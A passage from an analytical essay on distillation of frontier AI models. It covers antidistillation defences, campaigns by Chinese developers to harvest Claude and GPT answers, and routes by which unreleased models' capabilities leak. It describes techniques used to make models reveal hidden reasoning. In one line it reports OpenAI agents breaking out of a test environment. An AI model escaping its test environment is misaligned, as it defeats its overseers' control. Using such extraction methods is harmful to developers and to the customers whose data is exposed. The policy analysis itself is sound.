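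Allouah and colleagues saw the same pattern on GSM8K. With no defence, the student reached about 57% accuracy. Antidistillation sampling held it to 34% if it trained on everything it received, but only to 52% if it was more selective. As a share of the undefended teacher's accuracy, the student's accuracy fell from 65% to 39% and 59%, respectively. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy by about five points and made each answer take 2.9 times as long to generate. A faster defence that Allouah and colleagues designed held the selective student to 49% and made generation take 1.6 times as long.

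They describe the leakage they measured as a lower bound, since a real distiller could do more than their student did. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence whose protection is overstated may be worse than none, because its owner stops looking for a better one. Neither group tested Anthropic's current defences, so their results don't contradict its claim that distillers now harvest far less data. But the results do make it risky to assume that altered answers will protect a released model.

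### Why no one outside can test a frontier model

The students in these experiments have between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Muse Spark Open is more than 25 times as large as the biggest of them. CNAS says a direct test would require training a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Researchers would need the developer's base model, its private training data, and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American providers. Outside analysts can't get any of these. Even if they could, CNAS says the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and it cites an Epoch AI projection of more than $1 billion by 2027.

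The results might also go out of date quickly. CNAS notes that distillers' methods keep changing and that their effects depend on the length of the task. Having a teacher grade 10,000-token solutions probably has a different effect from having it grade 10-million-token ones. CNAS still thinks controlled experiments at several model sizes would provide useful reference points, even if the results don't carry over exactly to the largest models.

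It is hard to say whether the small experiments understate or overstate what a large rival can recover. A bigger student can follow more of its teacher's reasoning, and the rival can collect millions of examples instead of 5,000. But a strong student has already made the easy gains, so it may recover less. Overstatement seems the more serious problem for GSM8K, where a student that could barely answer at first recovered half the gap or more.

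Nearly all of these experiments also stop before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that now matters most. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model its first examples, and that the large gains in capability come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning erased three quarters of the lead that a student had gained from more distillation. A recovery share measured straight after fine-tuning may therefore overstate how much the teacher contributes to a rival's finished model.

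## What Chinese developers have gained from American models' answers

Outsiders cannot run a controlled experiment on a frontier model, so evidence of what a large rival gains from its answers has to come from what large rivals have done. American companies have counted the requests they trace to Chinese developers, and benchmark scores show roughly how far the resulting models trail American ones. It is much harder to tell how much those requests improved the models.

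### The campaigns American companies have disclosed

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, and Lawfare later compared the reports. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

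Anthropic also explained how it identified the three companies. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and Anthropic caught the company before it released the model it was training.

In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, writing to two senators that operators tied to the company's Qwen laboratory had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

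The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Company | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
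| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, leaving out the June figure for Alibaba, which covers some of the same weeks. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times the total Anthropic reported for it in February, though some of the growth may reflect better detection. All of these are Anthropic's counts of its own traffic, and no outsider has verified them.

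Much of the effort went into extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer, then used that text to fine-tune its Qwen models. Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn the reference back into text. Another developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

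On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). According to iXBT's *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026), OpenAI found more than 15,000 users trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had shut the campaign down by 28 July.

Anthropic saw distillation attacks only on models that anyone could buy, mostly its Opus models, and none on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Z.ai tried distilling Fable 5, the strongest Claude on general sale, because it wanted cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, whose safeguards they thought weaker. Distillers will apparently settle for a somewhat weaker model if it is easier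 to use.

### Claude's answers under another name

Not all of those exchanges were training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If that rate was typical, forwarded requests account for about 2.8 million of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, or 12%. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

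This practice exposed customers' confidential information. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working passwords, which Moonshot then passed to an American company. DeepSeek passed on credentials for a Russian government database.

Resale alone earns money and keeps customers happy, but it doesn't improve the reseller's own model. If Anthropic closes the accounts, the customers get Kimi's or DeepSeek's own answers again. But the two companies also saved at least some of the exchanges for training, which gave them realistic prompts written by paying customers as well as Claude's answers. Xiaomi collected similar data without reselling anything. It took its users' sessions with its own MiMo models, replayed them through Claude, and kept the results. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect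 more of these sessions.

Resale may also have made the Chinese models look better than they were. Anyone who judged DeepSeek by using its service through an affected coding tool may have been partly judging Claude. Testers can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by running it themselves.

A developer can also gain from a model's release without training on its answers, by using the model for engineering work. Alibaba used Claude to help build training software and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and in research on model design. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, then used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already taken.

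### What the American agencies allege

In September 2026 the US government went further than the companies had, calling distillation the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and think the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

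They infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because buying answers through shared subscriptions and fake accounts is cheap compared with training a model. A company might do it on a huge scale for a modest gain.

Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong, or at least badly explained. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on 7 August 2025 and at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 also came out too late for the original R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps an entry called "GPT-4 Mini" are early enough.

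The agencies may have meant whole families of models. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1, and NIST, the US standards agency, published an evaluation of two later versions, R1-0528 and V3.1. Including those versions would explain why the list names Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. It would hardly explain GPT-5, which came out two weeks before V3.1, and it can't explain Sonnet 4.5, which came out after V3.1. DeepSeek may well have trained later models on these sources, but the list can't show that R1, the model that first persuaded people that Chinese developers had nearly caught up, depended on them.

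The claim about Moonshot is harder to settle. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026. Going by the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the US government restricted the model three days later. Anthropic shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The government later lifted the controls. Moonshot released K3 in July, and the press was arguing over its origins by the 23rd.

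Moonshot therefore had at most about six weeks between Fable 5's launch and K3's, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. Six weeks is too short to pre-train a large model, collect data and work it into a new training recipe, but it may be long enough to add some examples to a nearly finished model. People with direct knowledge told The Information that DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers for an upgrade of V4.1-Flash, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. DeepSeek launched the upgrade on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. But DeepSeek was updating an existing model, and Astra, unlike Fable 5, did not go off sale after three days.

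Anthropic's account also fits poorly with the agencies' claim. In the same month as the advisory, Anthropic wrote that only one of the distillation cases it described, Z.ai's abandoned attempt, involved a Fable or Mythos model. Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus. Moonshot may have bought Fable 5 transcripts from a reseller, or the agencies may know something that Anthropic doesn't. Without more evidence, Lambert's view of K3 is better supported.

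### Denials and the charge that everyone distils

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence for the American claims, and some praised K3's technical innovations. Because K3 is an open-weight model, outsiders can study its architecture, but they can't see its training data. A model with a new architecture can still be trained on another model's answers.

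Chinese officials have not denied that distillation happens. US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An American official said the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

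American firms have in turn been accused of doing much the same. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. In the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA trained student models on a Chinese model's reasoning. Beren Millidge, who works at the American AI company Zyphra, says that his company distils from other models. He adds that the big Western developers also distil, but from people. They pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire doctors, mathematicians and financiers to solve problems and write down their reasoning.

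That is a fair point about the technique, but the American companies object to the fake accounts and the broken terms. DeepSeek published R1's weights for others to use, and Mercor's experts get paid, whereas Anthropic forbids the use of Claude to train rival models without permission and doesn't sell Claude in China at all. How much Moonshot learned affects what Claude's weights are worth, but whether it broke Anthropic's terms does not.

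### The gap in months

One way to estimate what Chinese developers have gained is to look at how far behind they are. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reckons that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which gives a rough conversion:

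lag in months = 12 × gap in points / 15

| Date | Gap in points | Lag at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 | 21 months |
| January 2025 | about 3 | 2 months |
| November 2025 | about 9 | 7 months |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5 at 163, Kimi K3 at 158) | 5 | 4 months |

The first row understates the lag, because the frontier advanced only about half as fast before April 2024, and at that pace a 26-point gap corresponds to more than three years. The next two rows are also approximate. SCSP estimated the points by eye from a chart, and a one-point error shifts the lag by more than three weeks.

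The last row needs another correction because the two models came out at different times. If Fable 5 marked the frontier in June and the frontier moves 15 points a year, American models reached K3's level in about February. K3 came out in July, so the imitation lag, the time from an American model's release to the first rival that matches it, was about five months.

Other measurements are in the same range. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

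Benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that distilled models are more likely to do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse in general. Moonshot says that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor released in October, beat Astra on one coding test. Such a result calls for caution, and Moonshot ran the test itself. iXBT notes that the result has not been independently confirmed.

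The gap also widens whenever an American company releases a strong model and narrows when a Chinese company does, so an estimate from a single date can be off by several months. Such estimates include only models that outsiders can test, so an American developer that keeps its best model in-house will look less far ahead than it is.

### Why a narrow gap does not show its cause

SCSP warns against crediting distillation with keeping Chinese models only four or five months behind American ones. Benchmark scores cannot distinguish what Chinese engineers worked out for themselves from what their models learned from Claude or GPT.

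The timing somewhat weakens the agencies' case. By January 2025 the gap had already shrunk from 26 points to about 3. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from "at least late 2024", Moonshot's from at least mid-2025, and those of Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun from late 2025. So most of the narrowing came before nearly all of the campaigns they describe. During 2025, as more companies began campaigns, the gap grew from 3 points to 9.

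This isn't conclusive either. Chinese developers may have distilled quietly before anyone was tracking it, and answers from OpenAI's models were spreading across the web from late 2022. The gap might also have grown more in 2025 without distillation. But the order of events doesn't fit the simple account that the campaigns closed the gap.

Rivals can catch up in several other ways. Epoch AI points out that once one company shows something is possible, others put a lot of effort into it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computing. Ideas spread when researchers change jobs and talk to one another. Chinese companies also produce ideas of their own, including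 the reinforcement learning method behind R1, which others have since adopted. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the steady gap is that the difference in computing power between the two countries' developers hasn't changed much.

Comparing developers' computing power also gives a rough estimate of what distillation can do. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation made up the difference, a developer with a tenth of the computing could match the leader. Epoch AI studied small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. To reach the same scores without those answers, a model would have needed a hundred or more times as much pre-training for competition maths, but only a few times as much for graduate-level science.

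The students' scores were just as uneven. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% in maths against R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% in science against R1's 71.5%. From a wider range of evidence, which it describes as patchy, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage several-fold without closing it. That guess is loose enough to be consistent with both sides' views.

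### Core strategy or useful shortcut

The view that distillation is essential rests partly on statements by Anthropic. In February it wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that distillation had brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic is well placed to know, since it can distil its own models under controlled conditions, but it gave no figures. It also competes with the Chinese developers and supports the export controls that the claim helps to justify. CNAS's argument that an early gain from a teacher compounds through later training did poorly in the small experiment that came closest to testing it.

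Even within the US government, claims vary about how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. A White House memorandum from April conceded that distillers can't reproduce American models' full capabilities and instead make similar models to sell more cheaply, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. But two people who know the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

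Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents for the same article. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-weight Qwen model. An Alibaba paper from April 2025 described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026 another group was still using GPT-4o, then nearly two years old, to teach a small model to coordinate software agents.

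The review shows that distillation is common and that Chinese researchers write about it openly, but it provides much less evidence about frontier models. Most of the projects it covers used distillation to make small, cheap models for specific tasks, often from old teacher models. Beijing encourages this as a way to spread AI through China's factories. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

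Lambert, Millidge and the investor Kevin Xu all see distillation as a useful shortcut. Lambert and Millidge think so because reinforcement learning now brings most of the gains. Xu gives commercial reasons in his newsletter, Interconnected. After visiting most of the leading Chinese developers, he concluded that they distil because they are short of good data. China has no equivalent of Scale or Mercor, and one team told him the data it had tried from Chinese vendors was too poor to be worth the money.

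Xu thought this explained why Anthropic had named only DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. These are independent companies, whereas Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses and would need distillation much less. His explanation looked weaker within months, when Anthropic accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi and said Alibaba's campaign was the largest it had measured. Alibaba may still be able to manage without Claude, but it evidently considers Claude's answers worth a large effort.

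Xu and Millidge think that Chinese companies could replace American models' answers if they had to. China has plenty of experts to hire, and a data industry is far easier to build than an advanced chip industry. Millidge suspects that Chinese developers distil because it is vastly cheaper than paying people and nearly as good. Xu expects that losing access would cause a temporary setback that would hurt the independent companies most.

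By late November 2026 there was some evidence that safeguards against distillation were slowing at least one Chinese developer. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. A Reuters report in The Business Times quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible for the delay. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, a month or two late, until new American limits on overseas computing threatened to push the launch into 2027. Moonshot has slowed too, but it is more worried about computing power. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses its overseas computers entirely.

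These are anonymous accounts of unfinished projects, and the safeguards may have more effect over time. The delays are also an imperfect test because distillers could still turn to other models. Anthropic announced the fall in data harvested from its models in the same month as the reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot were training on OpenAI's Astra. Still, the delay so far is closer to Xu's temporary setback than to what one would expect from the agencies' account. If distillation were the core of Z.ai's strategy, losing much of it should have delayed the company by more than a few weeks.

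How much distillation helps Chinese developers affects what stolen weights are worth to them. They would probably have caught up with a released American model eventually even without its answers, and distillation lets them do it sooner. The time it saves is the only part of the imitation lag that depends on release, and the evidence from Z.ai suggests it may be only a few months. If so, a stolen model would lose much of its value to a Chinese developer within a year or so, whether or not its owner ever released it.

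## How an unreleased model's capability can still leak

Outsiders can get some of an unreleased model's answers to learn from. The case for early theft assumes they get none, which is not literally true. Some organisations use new models months before the public can, and OpenAI has published hundreds of proofs by a model that outsiders cannot query. Developers also train the models they sell on text from models they keep private. But a little text is no use to a rival, which needs billions of tokens on subjects of its own choosing, preferably with the reasoning included. Most of these leaks supply nothing like that.

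### Preview partners and outside testers

When Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to partners in April 2026, it named 11 of them and let in about 40 other organisations, according to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter article. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also announced a price for after the preview, $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Suppose the partners spent all the credits at those prices, and the model read ten tokens for every one it wrote. Each million tokens of output would cost $125 + 10 × $25 = $375, and

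$100 million / $375 per million tokens ≈ 270 billion tokens

That is within the range of 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert thinks Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude. A limited preview can therefore give outsiders as much text as a large distillation campaign collects.

Anthropic knows who has access to Mythos Preview, logs misuse, and can cut off any customer in seconds. Partners presumably see no more of the model's reasoning than paying customers do. But the named partners include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which all train their own models, so Anthropic relies partly on competitors to keep to its terms. It has reported no distillation attacks on Mythos Preview, although a partner saving the answers it receives would be hard to detect.

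Tiwari (2026) points out in *Learning or Extraction?* that a provider's terms bind only the customer who accepts them, so a competitor who buys harvested answers from a data broker may breach no contract. Tiwari also argues that trade secret law fits ordinary distillation badly, because answers from a public API are not secret. That objection looks weaker for a preview, whose answers only the partners see. A developer might therefore do better in court over a leaked preview than over a released model, though this would hardly deter a foreign competitor.

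Partners may also publish some of the model's work, for instance as reports of security flaws. In May, over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed, so most of the findings were secret. Even after a fix, a rival who reads the bug report sees the result but not the search that led to it.

Outside evaluators, such as government institutes that test models before release, need far less text. A test with 1,000 tasks, ten attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt would produce 100 million tokens, under 2% of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set. Some evaluators may see model reasoning that is hidden from customers, which would make their files better training data than a partner's, but a rival would have to steal those files. Published scores also help rivals by showing what the model is good at, and therefore which prompts will be worth sending once it goes on sale.

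Developers sometimes also test upcoming models anonymously on public comparison sites such as LM Arena, where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Visitors can't choose which models answer. If a site drew two models at random from 50, each model would appear in one comparison out of 25, so a rival who wanted a million answers from the unreleased model would have to send about 25 million prompts, then work out which answers came from it. The rival would get only the final text, and if the tests went well the developer would probably release the model soon anyway.

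A developer's own agents may also leave text on outside systems if they break out of a test environment, though probably not much. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026.

### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

OpenAI has repeatedly published mathematics by models that it had not released. In February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. Shortly before Astra went on sale, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, each with the model's own narration of its thinking. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down. The largest batch came on 6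 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection that runs to 722 manuscripts, from the same internal model as the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

The 722 manuscripts are impressive mathematics but very little training data. Assuming an average of 30,000 tokens each, they total about 22 million tokens. Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax is 7,000 to 18,000 times larger, and DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set was about 300 times larger. The collection would still be small even if the average manuscript were ten times as long.

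The manuscripts also leave out most of the model's work. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute, but OpenAI released only abridged summaries of the reasoning, and only for ten families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI also withheld the prompts, though a rival can often guess the prompt from the theorem. A written proof contains an argument, but not the failed attempts and changes of plan that led to it.

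The proofs may be more useful as exercises than as text to imitate. Many have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, so a rival could use them for reinforcement learning with a reliable automatic reward. Most models would fail the full problems every time and learn nothing from them, but a rival could train a model on the smaller steps within a long Lean proof, because a program can check each attempt. OpenAI released the manuscripts under an open-source licence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so a rival who trains on them probably does nothing wrong.

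A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A rival that trained its model on such a pair to translate proofs into Lean would teach it a mistake.

The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing hard problems on private models. Publishing prompts would make the manuscripts slightly better training data. Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use for fundamental forces, but withheld the 1,147-page text. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and first wants to be convinced that it is correct, so the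 secrecy seems to have little to do with distillation.

Publishing a result gives it away, even if the ability to find the next one stays private. Some of the October manuscripts improve important computer algorithms. A rival that wanted one of these faster algorithms now has it, without distilling or stealing anything.

### Distilling the internal model at second hand

The most important leak is through the products that developers sell. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into products, and Lambert notes that they keep some models in-house to write training data. Suppose a developer has an internal model that is too expensive or too dangerous to sell. It collects the model's solutions to hard problems, filters them, and trains a product on what is left. A rival that queries the product and trains on its answers can then pick up some of the skills the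 product learned from the internal model, without ever seeing the internal model's output.

The developer's half of this process should work much better than the rival's, because the developer has the internal model's weights and doesn't have to get past the API's defences.

Suppose the internal model scores 80% on some test, the product would score 40% without learning from it, and the rival's model scores 30%. The rival's recovery share is 50%, so distillation closes half the gap between its model and any model it can query. If it could query the internal model, it would reach 30 + 0.5 × (80 − 30) = 55%. If it could query only a product that had learned nothing from the internal model, it would reach 30 + 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 35%. Direct access to the internal model would therefore give the rival 20 more points. How many of those points the rival can get through the product depends on how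 well the developer has distilled the internal model into it.

| Share of its gap to the internal model that the product closes | Product's score | Rival's score | Points the rival gains from the internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 35% | 0 of 20 |
| 30% | 52% | 41% | 6 of 20 |
| 60% | 64% | 47% | 12 of 20 |
| 90% | 76% | 53% | 18 of 20 |

The last column always matches the first, because the rival's recovery share cancels out. If the product closes a share a of its gap and the rival's recovery share is b, then

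fraction that reaches the rival = b·a·(80 − 40) / b·(80 − 40) = a

A developer that releases a product with 60% of its internal model's lead also gives a rival 60% of what the rival would have gained by querying the internal model.

Real recovery shares are not constant, so an estimate that assumes they are could be too high or too low. A rival may learn more easily from a product close to its own level, as some small student models learned more easily from weaker teachers. But the product may be unable to solve the hardest problems that the internal model can, and then it would give the rival no correct answers to learn from. An unreleased model is worth the most for those same problems.

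### What is known about Claude Sonnet

In Interconnects, Lambert cites Claude Sonnet as a case of a student model overtaking its teacher. He recalls a time when Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was ahead of the larger Opus, and thinks this was Sonnet 3.5. He attributes much of its success to Anthropic distilling it well from Opus checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

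Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on DeepSeek that no bigger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, he was rejecting rumours that Anthropic had used a more advanced, unreleased model, such as Opus 3.5, to write Sonnet's training data.

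Amodei had a motive to deny it, because he was arguing that Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and an expensive hidden teacher would have undermined his comparison with DeepSeek. But he was in a position to know, and his denial is specific, whereas Lambert was writing from outside the company, was unsure of the version and gave no source. Sonnet 3.5 is therefore a poor example, though the denial doesn't cover how Anthropic trained its later models.

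DeepSeek-R1 is a better-documented case. Much of its fine-tuning data came from an earlier version of the model, which DeepSeek apparently never released. The students that NVIDIA trained on R1's answers therefore learned indirectly from a model that NVIDIA could not query. But the earlier version was no stronger than R1, so the case shows that students can learn from an unreleased model this way, not that they can gain abilities the released model lacks. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 gives a clearer example. It says that Meta distilled Maverick, which it released, from Behemoth, a stronger model that it kept in-house. It is reasonable to infer from Anthropic's general statement and Lambert's that other developers do the same, but the size of the effect is a guess.

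The route can have more than two steps. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, describes a developer that uses data from a GPT model to train a small model to convert PDFs into clean text. The small model then produces a much larger dataset, on which the developer trains another model from scratch. Lambert asks whether that last model is distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious answer. He also writes that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, some of which probably learned from Claude. If each step passed on half of the advantage it received, only an eighth would survive three steps, so long chains would matter much less than short ones.

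American competitors can also use this route. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly."

### What developers can hold back

A developer can choose which of its internal model's skills go into a product. It might leave out examples of hacking, or sell the same model with more restrictions, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 while reserving Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Such filtering is unlikely to be complete. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model trained on many harmless coding and defensive security answers may learn skills that also help with attacks.

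Hiding the product's reasoning also protects the internal model. If the product learned its reasoning from the internal model, anyone who extracts that reasoning gets closer to the internal model's capability. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks recovered the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. If that improvement holds up against real distillers, rivals will have to learn from final answers and summaries, which transferred less capability in the small experiments. The new safeguards don't affect text that distillers had already collected.

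### Stealing the outputs

A thief inside the developer's network could steal the internal model's stored answers instead of its weights and train another model on them, which is distillation without an API. Staff who use the model for coding and research create records of its answers, and a team preparing a product may have a finished training set. The thief would get the model's full reasoning, probably with the errors and duplicates that a distiller would otherwise have to remove already gone.

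The files are also much smaller than the weights. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a set of 6.4 billion tokens, the size of DeepSeek-R1's, needs about 26 gigabytes. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which take up 800 to 1,600 gigabytes at one or two bytes each, or 30 to 60 times as much. A security team that watches for very large transfers could miss the smaller files.

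The stolen text is worth less than the weights, because the thief cannot ask the model anything new or use it to grade a student model's attempts. The campaigns that companies have disclosed also did not involve stealing stored text. In the one that OpenAI stopped in 2026, the operators got the hidden reasoning by manipulating the model through its normal interface, without breaking into a database or reaching stored conversations, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Breaking in is harder than opening fake accounts, and rivals had little need to do it while the best models were on sale. Developers that withhold their strongest models make breaking in more attractive, so they should protect training sets and usage records about as carefully as weights.

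### Learning the methods

Rivals can also learn how a developer built a model without seeing any text it produced. In 2025 OpenAI tested an experimental model on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It had no plans to release the model in the following months, yet its researchers discussed the training in public. They told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning and that, towards the end, they let the model think for hours instead of minutes and saw surprising gains. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, confirmed that the model relied on new general-purpose techniques but gave no details, according to The Decoder. This was not enough for competitors to copy the model, but it showed them that much longer thinking was worth the computing cost.

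Detailed methods also spread. Amodei praised DeepSeek's published improvements in engineering efficiency and expected American and Chinese developers to adopt them soon. DeepSeek shared those deliberately, but departing staff can take methods that a developer wants to keep secret.

A rival can sometimes learn what to work on from a rumour alone. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts from OpenAI's statement that the company then set its internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and that its agents had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI also credited a leap in its model's performance, so the rumour did not give it the ability to find the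 proof.

A company that learns a method still has to pay for the training, a cost that stolen weights would save it. Leaked methods therefore reduce the weights' value more for rivals with plenty of computing power than for those short of it. Unlike a model's answers, methods can leak long before release, and they can make the weights less valuable while the model is still in training.

### When the claim holds

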